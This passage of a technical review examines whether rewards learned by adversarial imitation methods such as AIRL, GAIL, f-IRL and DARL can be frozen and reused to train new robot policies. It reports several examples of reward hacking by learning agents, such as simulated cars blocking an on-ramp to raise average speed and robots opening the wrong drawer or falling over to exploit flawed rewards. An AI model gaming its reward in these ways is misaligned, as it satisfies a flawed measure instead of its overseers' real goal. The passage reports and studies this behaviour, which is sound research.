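Dropping the action from g made the reward easier to reuse, but it also made AIRL worse at imitation. Fu and colleagues measured this on four standard tasks without changing the environment: swinging up a pendulum, running as an ant, swimming as a jointed chain, and running as the "half-cheetah", a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The reward kept updating alongside the policy, so the scores measure how well the reward guided the policy during training.

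| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state and action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

These scores, from Fu and colleagues, are again means over five runs. The state-only restriction lowers the score only slightly on the pendulum and the swimmer. It lowers the score by about 12% on the ant and by more than half on Half-Cheetah, from 1,839.8 to 891.9. On Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL still scores far above a random policy but well below GAIL.

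One possible cause is that the standard Half-Cheetah reward subtracts a penalty for large torques, which a function of the state alone cannot represent directly. But the standard ant reward has a similar penalty, and the loss on the ant was much smaller, so this is unlikely to be the only cause.

The transfer tasks barely test this weakness, because the expert's goal in each is mainly about states: being in state 0, reaching a place in the maze, or moving forward. A goal that depended on the action itself, as when the expert was rewarded for pulling the left lever, would be harder for a state-only reward to capture. Fu and colleagues did not try such a goal, and they ran no transfer test on Half-Cheetah, where the state-only reward performed worst.

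"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" concludes that AIRL performs on par with GAIL at ordinary imitation and vastly outperforms it at transfer. Both claims fit the scores, though GAIL's score in the transfer tests is for a policy rather than a reward. But the claims describe two different versions of AIRL. The version that matched GAIL at imitation used a reward that depended on both state and action, and this kind of reward failed to transfer on the maze and the ant. The version whose reward did transfer scored little more than half as much as GAIL at imitation on Half-Cheetah. Someone who wanted both a good imitator and a reusable reward might have had to run AIRL twice.

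## Training a new policy on a frozen reward

In 2020, Ni and colleagues ran the retraining test missing from the original AIRL transfer experiments. They trained several imitation methods on simulated robots, froze the learned rewards, and trained new policies on them under the same dynamics. New policies trained on rewards from two of the methods performed nearly as well as the expert, while the one trained on AIRL's reward scored slightly below zero.

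This is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim in the paper's introduction that adversarial rewards are disposable, because AIRL had not learned to imitate in this study, and Ni and colleagues did not retrain any of the robots on GAIL's reward.

### How f-IRL keeps its reward

One of the two successful methods was f-IRL, which Ni and colleagues developed. The f in its name refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of the distance between two distributions, and is unrelated to AIRL's f. The method trains a discriminator as GAIL does, but uses it only to take a measurement. A separate network represents the reward, which depends only on the state.

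In each round, the policy trains for a while on the current reward. The discriminator then learns to tell the expert's states from the learner's. From its output D, the ratio D/(1−D) estimates the density ratio, which is how many times more often the expert visits a state than the learner does. Finally, a gradient step on the reward network raises the reward of states in trajectories with high density ratios and lowers it for states in trajectories with low ratios.

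Suppose a robot chooses between room A and room B, the episode ends there, and the expert goes to A 80% of the time. The reward network starts at 0 for both rooms, so a maximum-entropy policy picks each room half the time. An ideal discriminator outputs 0.615 for A and 0.286 for B, which gives expert-to-learner ratios of 1.6 and 0.4. In one version of f-IRL, the update in this one-step case is the expert's frequency minus the learner's, times a step size. With a step size of 1, A's reward rises to 0.3, B's falls to −0.3, and the maximum-entropy policy now goes to A 65% of the time. The updates shrink as the learner approaches 80%, where the two rewards differ by 1.386, the logarithm of the expert's 4-to-1 odds.

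At that point the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both rooms, as GAIL's would. Both ratios are 1, so f-IRL's update is zero and its reward network keeps its values. A new maximum-entropy policy trained on those frozen values goes to A 80% of the time.

The other successful method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, is older and needs no discriminator. It raises the reward of states the expert visits and lowers the reward of states the learner visits. In the room example, its updates are identical to f-IRL's.

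The derivations of both methods assume that the policy is optimal for the current reward before each reward update. If that held, the final policy would be optimal for the final reward. In practice, Ni and colleagues gave the policy only ten episodes between updates and started each round from the previous round's policy. They also calculated f-IRL's update on a mixture of expert and learner trajectories, because the exact version learned slowly while the learner was far from the expert. The theory therefore did not guarantee that the frozen rewards would work.

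### The retraining scores

The four robots were the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Ni and colleagues trained every policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy algorithm that learns from both stored and new experience. They gave each imitation method a single expert trajectory. The table shows the ground-truth return as a share of the expert's, with f-IRL's figures averaged over its three versions.

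| Reward and policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL, original policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL, original policy | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| AIRL, original policy | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL, new policy | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

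For the two successful methods, the new policies did about as well as the originals, and better on Ant. Maximum-entropy IRL's score of 0.54 on Ant is an average over three runs with a mean of 3,179 points and a standard deviation of 2,721, so at least one policy probably got stuck. The reward itself may have been good, but it's hard to be sure because the paper gives no spread for the retraining scores and doesn't identify which runs supplied the rewards.

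On HalfCheetah, AIRL's reward trained a new policy less well than it had trained the original one, which fits the suspicion that an adversarial reward depends on the policy it was learned with. But this is weak evidence, because the original policy reached only 19% of the expert's return, so the reward had probably captured little of the task. On the other three robots, AIRL imitated the expert so badly that Ni and colleagues skipped the retraining test.

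The poor imitation is surprising, because state-only AIRL reached 49% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah and 71% on Ant in the 2017 benchmarks. Ni and colleagues rebuilt AIRL with SAC in place of TRPO, and report that it failed everywhere except HalfCheetah "even after tremendous tuning". Part of the HalfCheetah gap comes from their stronger expert. It scored about 12,400, so AIRL's 0.19 is roughly 2,370 points, which is more than the 1,811 that the 2017 expert scored. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of the robot. A stronger expert doesn't explain the result on Ant, where AIRL scored below zero. Whatever the cause, the −0.03 comes from the frozen reward of a failed AIRL run, and a successful run might have produced a better one.

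One adversarial method in the benchmark, f-MAX-RKL, did imitate well. It trains an ordinary, unrestricted discriminator and uses log D − log(1−D) as the reward. Its policy reached 0.94 on Hopper, level with f-IRL. Training a new Hopper policy on its frozen discriminator would have been a fair test of the claim that adversarial rewards are useless after training. But Ni and colleagues didn't run this test, because they classed f-MAX-RKL as a method that recovers no reward.

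Ni and colleagues did examine trained GAIL and f-MAX-RKL discriminators in a much simpler setting. A point starts in one corner of a square room, and the learned reward should make it spread its time evenly over the floor. The rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL rose with distance from the starting corner, which makes sense because the far side is harder to reach. The two discriminators gave a different pattern of rewards, which Ni and colleagues say does not produce an even spread. This is evidence against reusing them, but it comes from one toy room. The follow-up experiment only added each reward as a shaping term to a new task's own reward, so it didn't test the discriminators alone.

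### The borrowed figures for the disabled ant

Ni and colleagues also report a transfer test on the ant with two disabled legs, but most of the scores in their five-method comparison are not new. The AIRL score of 130.3 and the ground-truth score of 315.5 match the 2017 figures to the decimal. In their appendix, Ni and colleagues attribute the AIRL and GAIL scores to Fu and colleagues. They don't give a source for the ground-truth score, but an exact match by chance is very unlikely.

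The GAIL value that Ni and colleagues give, −29.9, seems to be a copying error. GAIL's unchanged policy scored −29.9 in the 2017 maze and −58.8 on the disabled ant. The ranking is the same with either number, since both are far below the scores of every learned reward in the table.

The new measurements are therefore 145.5 for maximum-entropy IRL and 141.1 for f-IRL. Both non-adversarial rewards could get the disabled ant moving, with scores near AIRL's published 130.3. These results don't show how AIRL compares under the same conditions, because Ni and colleagues' own AIRL run scored below 130.3 and they printed the older number instead. A second table in the appendix lists 232.5 for f-IRL, but that score comes from the best seed with up to 50 demonstrations, and the table repeats the old figures for the other methods.

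### What a constant reward can achieve

Retraining experiments also need a control for the survival incentive that a constant reward creates. This incentive can affect scores in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, because their episodes normally end when the robot falls or leaves a permitted range of postures.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect. They fixed the output of an untrained GAIL discriminator at 0.5 for every state and action, then trained a policy on the resulting constant reward. On Hopper the policy scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's return. Although it was trained without demonstrations, it beat behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's actions directly from demonstrations.

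The 1,000 probably reflects a survival bonus. Hopper's usual ground-truth reward includes 1 point for every step the robot stays up, and a full episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a hopper that stood still would score about 1,000. That is 0.28 of what Ni and colleagues' expert scored. The same bonus would give about 0.19 on Walker2d and 0.17 on Ant. f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL scored far higher on these robots, from 0.79 to 0.93, so a survival incentive is unlikely to explain their results. It could, however, explain a score of 0.3 from a hopper retrained on a learned reward.

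The sign of the reward can also harm retraining. State-only AIRL recovers a reward only up to an unknown constant, which is harmless only when every episode has the same length. On Hopper, where falling ends the episode, the expert earns about 3.6 points per step. If a learned reward were correct except for being 5 points too low at each step, a full 1,000-step episode of expert hopping would total about −1,400, while falling over after ten steps would total about −50 at worst. A new policy trained on this reward should learn to fall over immediately. When retraining fails on such a robot, the only problem may therefore be the reward's offset, which could be fixed by adding a constant.

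Positive rewards cause the problem in tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal where the episode ends. The expert walks straight to the goal, while the learner steps back from the middle to the start once before finishing. An ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for the step from start to middle, 0 for the step back and 2/3 for the step to the goal. With GAIL's −log(1−D) reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the straight route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. In adversarial training, the next discriminator could respond to the detour. If this discriminator were frozen, the best policy would be to walk back and forth between the start and the middle forever, which earns about 34.8.

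Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the episode has ended, so that stopping can be good or bad depending on what the expert did. Anyone who freezes a reward learned this way also has to keep the reward for that state. According to the documentation of imitation, the open-source library, this remedy does not go far enough. The rule for ending an episode still leaks information about the task, and the remedy only lets every algorithm exploit that information equally. In some common tasks, an algorithm only needs to learn the sign of the reward. By default, the library blocks training with GAIL or AIRL where episode lengths vary, and it recommends versions of the tasks with fixed lengths. In those versions, a robot that falls over stays on the floor until time runs out, and it cannot learn anything from a constant reward.

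HalfCheetah's episodes have a fixed length, so survival can't explain AIRL's −0.03 there. For the other robots, an easy precaution is to train one new policy on a constant reward of +1 per step and another on −1, with the same optimizer and training budget as for the frozen reward. The policy trained on the frozen reward should score higher than the better of these two.

### Retraining on GAIL's reward

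Four years after f-IRL, *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) directly tested retraining from scratch on a GAIL-type reward. It trained a GAIL-based method's discriminator on states alone, using 100 expert trajectories, and then optimised a new policy on the final reward in the same environment. On Ant, the new policy's ground-truth score was negative. On Hopper, Walker and a simulated humanoid, the new policies stopped improving well below the expert's level.

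This is much better evidence than the AIRL result in Ni and colleagues' table. The Ant result is especially bad. In the usual version of that task, an ant that stood still would collect the survival bonus, so the frozen reward may have been worse than a positive constant. The plateaus are harder to interpret without a constant-reward control, because a hopper that had learned only to stand would also plateau.

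Sapora and colleagues attribute the failure to how little the policy trains between reward updates. The slower methods that GAIL replaced trained a policy fully on each new reward, which tested what behavior that reward would produce. GAIL takes only small policy steps between updates, so it skips this test. This must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, since Ni and colleagues also cut policy training short and their rewards could still train new policies. They did not cut it as short, though. f-IRL trained its policy for ten episodes between reward updates, which can amount to 10,000 steps, while their version of AIRL updated its reward every 1,000 steps.

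The failure also seems to be fixable. Sapora and colleagues averaged the rewards of five discriminators, restarted the learner's policy at random during training, and kept data from earlier policies because forgetting was another suspected cause. Retraining then worked significantly better, although it took a long time on Walker and Ant. The demonstrations and the robots were the same, so the poor rewards were at least partly due to the training procedure.

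More recently, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained new policies on GAIL's frozen reward in an Arctic shipping simulation. These policies did far better than random moves, though not as well as policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward. So a GAIL reward can retain useful information after training, but not reliably. Choosing a route may be an easier test than controlling a legged robot, where a small error in the reward can produce a policy that makes the robot fall.

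In character animation, practitioners have mostly avoided the question of reuse. *AMP* (2021), the paper that introduced adversarial motion priors, trained a separate discriminator from scratch for every policy and suggested that broader training data might make transfer to new tasks possible. A newer technique, score-matching motion priors, does not use an adversary. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes first training a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on short sequences of the expert's actions, and then freezing it. During policy training, the method adds noise to the learner's actions and rewards the learner when the model identifies the noise accurately, which it does best on expert-like actions. This reward does not depend on the learner, so it is the same for every new policy. But it only keeps the style of movement close to the expert's, and a separate task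 reward has to specify the goal.

### The same failure without a discriminator

Rewards can fail at retraining even when no discriminator is involved. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied rewards learned from preferences, where a labeller sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. As in adversarial imitation, a policy trains alongside the reward and supplies the clips. However, the labels came from a simulated labeller that preferred clips with a higher ground-truth reward, with some randomness. These labels don't depend on how good the policy is, so the reward need not flatten when the learner is perfect, and the one-half problem can't arise.

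On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

The likely reason is that the labeller saw a narrower range of behaviour with 8 million steps. The policy was soon good, so nearly all the clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million steps they ranged from stumbling to running. A reward trained mostly on comparisons between good runs and slightly better ones has little basis for ranking a new policy's early stumbles. Luo and colleagues suspected the same weakness in late discriminators. If they are right, the best-looking imitation run is a poor guide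 to which reward to keep.

Their second experiment points to a different weakness. An agent moves between two rooms joined by a narrow doorway and earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely goes out, so the labeller gets few examples from the outer room, and the reward network's values there are close to arbitrary. Sometimes one of them is higher than any value in the inner room. This doesn't affect the original policy, but a new policy optimised on the frozen reward goes straight to that spot. With a single reward network, many new policies did better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the networks seldom assign mistakenly high values to the same place.

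McKinney and colleagues used an environment small enough to calculate each new policy exactly, so the optimizer did not cause the retraining failures. The original policy scored about the same with one network as with five, so that score alone could not distinguish a reward that retrained reliably from one that did not. McKinney and colleagues conclude that a method that fails this test shouldn't be described as learning a reward function, since the reward has only helped to train one policy. That conclusion seems right for adversarial imitation too.

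Some preference-based rewards do pass. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In their traffic simulation, for example, the hand-written reward is higher when average speed is higher, and automated cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge. They learn the correction from comparisons between the current policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. New policies trained on the repaired rewards from different random seeds performed reliably.

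They also trained for longer than the repair process had. The longer runs did as well or better in the traffic task and a pandemic-policy task, but performance eventually got worse in a task that involved giving insulin to a diabetic patient. A frozen reward can therefore pass a retraining test of one length and fail a longer one. A single final score, like those in the f-IRL table, doesn't show what would have happened after another few million steps.

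A policy's task success can rise even when the reward is faulty. *CriticHack* (2026) examines reward models that score a robot's work from camera images and a written instruction. After training on such a reward, the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. The reward model still passed the two usual checks, because task success rose and the model accurately scored successes above failures.

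If training keeps the new policy close to the old one, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each behaviour by the exponential of its reward, then rescales. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer 20% of the time, opens the wrong one 10% of the time, and otherwise does nothing useful, with rewards of 3, 2 and 0. After training, it opens the right drawer 74% of the time and the wrong one 14% of the time. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it scores higher than the useless attempts, which become rarer. Ground-truth return would show only that the new policy does well but not perfectly, so a retraining test should also record what the policy does when it fails.

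## How a discriminator forgets earlier policies

Once the original GAIL policy moves almost as well as the expert, the score the discriminator gives to a fall no longer affects its training loss. A new policy trained on the frozen reward stumbles at first, and the discriminator may not have trained on that behavior for millions of steps.

In a neural network, all the outputs depend on the same weights. An update that helps the discriminator tell the expert from a near-perfect imitator also shifts its outputs for falls and stumbles, and the current data contain nothing to shift them back. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it affects neural networks generally when they train on one task after another. Training only on current data would do little harm if the discriminator were a look-up table, because the entry for a behaviour the learner had given up would stay as the early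 rounds left it.

*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) describes the same problem in image generation. Once the discriminator has forgotten an old kind of fake image, the generator can go back to producing it, and training may cycle. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) connects this to the one-half result by noting that a discriminator facing a perfect generator need not retain any useful features. During training, the discriminator can relearn what it forgot as soon as the old behaviour returns, so forgetting may do little harm to imitation and still ruin a frozen reward.

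### Scoring old data with saved discriminators

To look for forgetting directly, Luo and colleagues trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved a copy of the discriminator every five iterations. Separately, they trained a policy from scratch on the ground-truth reward and kept the data from each iteration, which ranged from flailing to expert running. They then scored all of these data with every saved discriminator.

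Early discriminators correctly classified poor running as non-expert. Those from the end of training mostly failed to, although they were better at identifying high-return data. As a result, the late discriminators gave higher rewards to poor running than to good running. Such a reward would push a new policy towards running badly, whereas a flat reward would leave it where it started.

The early copies of the discriminator could classify the poor data, so the late ones must have lost that ability. But forgetting explains only why poor running scored too high. Good running also scored too low, which may have a different cause. The good data came from a policy that had never imitated the demonstrations, so it could have earned a high return with a gait unlike the expert's. If so, the final discriminator correctly recognized that the data weren't the expert's, but its scores were a poor measure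 of how well the robot was running.

The experiment covers only one robot, but it suggests that keeping a buffer of recent samples isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Luo and colleagues list settings that give GAIL's discriminator a buffer of 100,000 samples, with 10,000 added each iteration. If they used those settings here, the discriminator forgot earlier policies even though it was training on samples from the last ten iterations.

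### Reward consistency

To compare methods, Luo and colleagues define a score called reward consistency. They train a new policy on a frozen reward and, after each policy update, estimate its return under both the learned reward and the ground-truth reward. The score is the share of updates in which the two returns move in the same direction. If the returns moved independently and each was as likely to rise as to fall, the score would be about 0.5.

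DARL (dynamics-agnostic discriminator-ensemble reward learning) keeps a copy of the discriminator from every fifth iteration. After 500 iterations it has 100 copies, and its reward is the average of their −log(1−D) values. To make the reward less dependent on the dynamics, DARL also encodes the state and the action separately, gives the discriminator only these codes, and penalises codes that help to predict the next state. This should make it harder for the discriminator to base its reward on where an action led under the original dynamics.

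They learned each reward under normal gravity and reused it under varied gravity. Before each trajectory, the simulator set gravity to one of 20 values drawn from between 5.3 and 18 (normal gravity is about 9.8).

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action | GAIL | GAIL with full replay | VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
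| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

VAIL is a variant of GAIL that limits how much information about each input can pass through the discriminator. GAIL with full replay trains the discriminator on samples from the learner's whole history.

DARL scores far higher than the other methods. GAIL's 0.26 on Ant means that most policy updates changed the learned reward and the true reward in opposite directions. New policies trained on DARL's reward also earned about the same returns as policies trained on the ground-truth reward, while the other rewards failed to train a policy.

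The score can be unfair because it tests each reward only on the policies that reward produced. A reward that works improves its policy steadily, so both returns rise in most updates. If a reward fails early, its policy stays near where it started, and noise determines the direction of many small changes. A reward could therefore score badly because of one bad region near the start, even if it ranks everything else correctly. Scoring every reward on the same set of policies would have been fairer.

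Reward consistency also doesn't measure the size of each change. Suppose the learned return rises in each of 100 updates, while the true return rises by 10 in 90 of them and falls by 100 in the other ten. The consistency is 0.90, but the true return ends up 100 points lower than it began. The survival incentive is another problem, because staying up longer raises both returns. This may have inflated several methods' scores in the Hopper and Walker2d rows, but it can't explain DARL's 0.92 on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length.

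I'd be more careful with the AIRL figures.

Luo and colleagues say only that they derived each rival method's frozen reward from its final discriminator. They don't specify whether they froze g, f or the full training reward, which includes the old policy's action probabilities. They were also testing their own method, DARL, and they set the weight of its dynamics penalty separately for each robot, from 0.0003 on Hopper and Walker2d to 1.0 on Ant. DARL is sensitive to this weight, and someone without the ground-truth reward would have no obvious way to choose it.

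### Retraining with nothing changed

Tests under varied gravity can't separate the effects of forgetting from those of a reward's dependence on the dynamics. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues therefore trained new policies on the frozen rewards in the original environments. Policies trained on GAIL's final discriminator did not reach the expert's level on any of the four robots. Those trained on DARL's reward reached it on three, and on Hopper the reward worked better without the dynamics penalty.

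The GAIL rewards came from successful runs, in which the original policies reached 97% to 108% of the expert's return. That makes this a much fairer test than Ni and colleagues' retraining of AIRL's reward, where the imitation had failed.

On HalfCheetah, Luo and colleagues also varied how often they saved the discriminator. Averaging more saved copies generally gave better new policies, with or without changed gravity. When they kept the averaging but removed the dynamics penalty, the reward could still train a policy in the source environment, but under changed gravity the new policy learned nothing. Averaging alone therefore seems to fix the retraining problem but not the transfer problem.

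These results could reflect either forgetting or the flattening that comes with a near-perfect learner, because the early discriminators had neither problem and adding them to the average would help in both cases. The reversed ranking on HalfCheetah is better evidence for forgetting, because flattening alone would not make poor running score higher than good running.

When Luo and colleagues changed joint damping as well as gravity, a new Ant policy trained on DARL's reward did much worse than the old GAIL policy transferred without retraining.

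### Averaging, replay and earlier checkpoints

Averaging the rewards from early and late discriminators can help. Suppose an early discriminator outputs 0.1 for stumbling and 0.9 for running, and a late one outputs 0.8 for stumbling and 0.5 for running. With GAIL's reward, −log(1−D), the late one alone gives stumbling 1.61 and running 0.69. The average of the two gives stumbling 0.86 and running 1.50, which correctly ranks running higher. But this reward has no upper limit, so one very confident mistake can outweigh a correct answer. If the late discriminator had output 0.99 for stumbling, stumbling's average would be 2.36 and it would again get the higher reward. When the average covers 100 copies of the discriminator, it takes more than one such mistake to reverse the order.

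Replay instead changes the discriminator's training data. If the discriminator trains on samples from every past policy, its optimal output compares the expert with the average of those policies. In the earlier lever example, the expert pulls left 80% of the time. Suppose half of the stored data come from a learner that pulled at random and half from one that matched the expert, so 65% of the stored pulls are left. Maximum-entropy training on the frozen log-ratio reward then gives a new policy that pulls left 68% of the time. This preference is weaker than the expert's, but the reward still favors left even though the current learner already matches the expert.

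The benefit fades if training continues, because a replay buffer that stores everything still fills up with good behaviour, though more slowly. Once nine tenths of the stored data come from the perfect learner, the new policy pulls left only 54% of the time.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already used a replay buffer for the discriminator, but to reduce the number of environment steps needed for imitation. When Luo and colleagues tried full replay to prevent forgetting, reward consistency rose from 0.26 to 0.65 on Ant and from 0.60 to 0.74 on Walker2d, with a smaller gain on Hopper. On HalfCheetah it fell from 0.63 to 0.33. Poor imitation does not explain that drop, because the HalfCheetah policy trained with replay was the best imitator of the six, scoring 4,590 points against the expert's 3,930.

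When training AIRL and GAN-GCL, Fu and colleagues mixed in earlier policy samples from only the previous 20 iterations. On the ant, at 10,000 steps per iteration, that is 200,000 steps. By the end of a long run, these samples would show mostly competent behaviour. Fu and colleagues say only that mixing in earlier samples reduces the problem somewhat, and they give no comparison without it. Their transfer scores include whatever help it provided.

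Sapora and colleagues give the most useful comparison of remedies. They trained either one learner or five in parallel on Ant. At the end of training, they measured the correlation between the learned and ground-truth rewards on the states that the learner visited.

| Training procedure | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard, with all past data | 0.21 | 0.43 |
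| Standard, with random restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full method, without past data | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full method, without restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Keeping past data helped, but restarting the learner's policy from scratch during training helped more. This makes sense if the policy behaves badly for only a short part of a single run. A buffer preserves the data from that period, while each restart produces new bad behaviour to train the discriminator on. A larger reward network did not help the standard procedure, so the problem was probably not a lack of capacity.

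Another option is to pick a discriminator from earlier in training. In *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020) did this with state-only AIRL in simple video games because the final reward might be overfitted. They also used replay and did not test the choice of checkpoint separately. New agents trained on their rewards came close to the expert's performance, but it is hard to know how much the choice of checkpoint contributed.

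Choosing a checkpoint is also hard. If Luo and colleagues are right that each discriminator is reliable only near the policy it trained against, an early one could teach a new policy to stop falling but fail to distinguish mediocre running from good running. Finding the best compromise would require training a new policy with each candidate and having some way to score the results.

Forgetting also affects discriminators that judge text. *ColdGANs* (2020) reports that its discriminators did worse on samples from an earlier checkpoint of the same text generator, and replaces 1% of the discriminators' training examples with stored ones. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) still lists forgetting as a common failure when training language models against a discriminator, and mixes recent outputs with a sample from the whole history. Both papers used replay to stabilize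 training, and neither shows that the final discriminator would work as a frozen reward.

### Memorised demonstrations

A discriminator from late in training can also memorise the expert demonstrations it trained on. It then gives low scores to good behaviour that doesn't match them, whereas a discriminator that has forgotten earlier policies gives high scores to bad behaviour.

Xu and Denil (2019) observed this in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* with a simulated robot arm that learned to lift a banana-shaped object. The discriminator classified camera images. During training, Xu and Denil tested it on the 50 training demonstrations, on expert demonstrations it had never seen, and on recorded failures. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the training demonstrations but rejected more and more of the unseen expert ones. It correctly classified the failures throughout.

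This discriminator memorised without forgetting. Xu and Denil drew the learner's data from a replay buffer, which may have prevented forgetting by keeping early failures in the training data, but it did not prevent memorising. As the learner improves, its behaviour differs less from the demonstrator's, and incidental details of the recordings become the easiest way to tell the two apart.

In games with randomly generated levels, the discriminator can begin memorising almost at once. Sestini and colleagues describe an example game whose levels contain 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, which makes 60 combinations. If the expert has played only three of them, the discriminator can identify most of the learner's games by counting objects and enemies, regardless of how anyone plays. In an experiment with 40 demonstrations of a game where the player moves through connected rooms to find a goal,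 the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the reward was poor. Even 100 demonstrations were too few, though 1,000 were enough.

Their remedy was to let the learner practise only on the 40 levels that the expert had played. The discriminator could then no longer use the level to tell the learner from the expert, so it had to rely on behaviour. New agents trained on the resulting reward reached near-expert scores across the full range of levels.

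*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) uses the opening frames of each episode for a similar purpose. Neither the expert nor the learner has done much by then, so any difference between their frames is probably irrelevant to the task. The method penalises the discriminator for telling these frames apart.

Xu and Denil treated the learner's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, because a good learner often succeeds. Their training loss subtracts an estimate of the successes' contribution, based on the demonstrations and an assumed success rate. With a rate of 0.5, the discriminator accepted all the unseen expert demonstrations and still rejected the failures. It classified nearly everything as a failure when the rate was too low, and as a success when the rate was too high. A discriminator that still separates success from failure at the end of training looks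 like a better candidate for reuse than GAIL's, but Xu and Denil used theirs only to guide the policy trained alongside it and never trained a new policy on a frozen copy.

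## Comparing learned rewards with the true reward in a maze

Training a new policy on a learned reward tests only the behaviour that policy ends up with, so it can miss mistakes in the reward. Suppose an expert prefers room A to room B and room B to room C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A new policy trained on this reward goes to room A and gets a perfect score. If someone later locks room A, a policy trained on the same reward goes to room C, the expert's last choice. A low score doesn't prove that the reward is wrong either, because the policy training may have failed.

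In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give both reasons for comparing a learned reward directly with the ground-truth reward. They made this comparison for AIRL in the maze from the 2017 transfer experiments, then checked it by training new policies on the same rewards.

### EPIC distance

Comparing two rewards number by number would be misleading, because shaping and rescaling change the numbers but not the best policy. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, removes both. It starts by replacing the reward of each transition with

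C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, taken over random actions and random next states, and M is the average of m over all states. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s, which also lowers m(s) by Φ(s), so subtracting m(s) adds Φ(s) back. The other two terms cancel the rest of the shaping.

The next step is to choose a set of transitions and calculate ρ, the Pearson correlation between the two rewards' C values over that set. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2). Adding a constant or scaling by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so two rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.707, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

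For example, suppose an agent in room X or Y can either stay where it is or move to the other room. Let γ = 0.5, and let all four possible steps be equally common. The true reward is 1 for any step that ends in Y. The shaped reward is the true reward plus shaping with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 2. The wrong reward is 1 for any step that changes rooms.

| Step | True | Shaped | Wrong | C, true | C, shaped | C, wrong |
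|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For the shaped reward, the average is 1 for leaving X and −1 for leaving Y, and M is 0. The corrected reward for the step from X to Y is therefore 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The correction reduces the distance between the true and shaped rewards from 0.38 to 0. After the correction, the wrong reward is 0.707 from the true one.

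Under EPIC, AIRL's f and g are the same distance from the ground-truth reward because f is a shaped version of g, so it doesn't matter which one the experimenter freezes. But EPIC's theory assumes that episodes never end, so the distance doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward. When episodes can end, a negative constant can lead a robot to learn to fall over to end the episode sooner.

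### Four learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues compared four learned rewards. One came from regression, in which they fitted a network directly to the ground-truth reward of sampled transitions. Another came from preference learning, in which they used the ground-truth reward to label which of two short trajectories was better. The other two came from AIRL, trained on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. One of these depended only on the state, and the other also depended on the action. AIRL's results varied a lot between runs, so they did five runs and kept the one with the highest ground-truth return.

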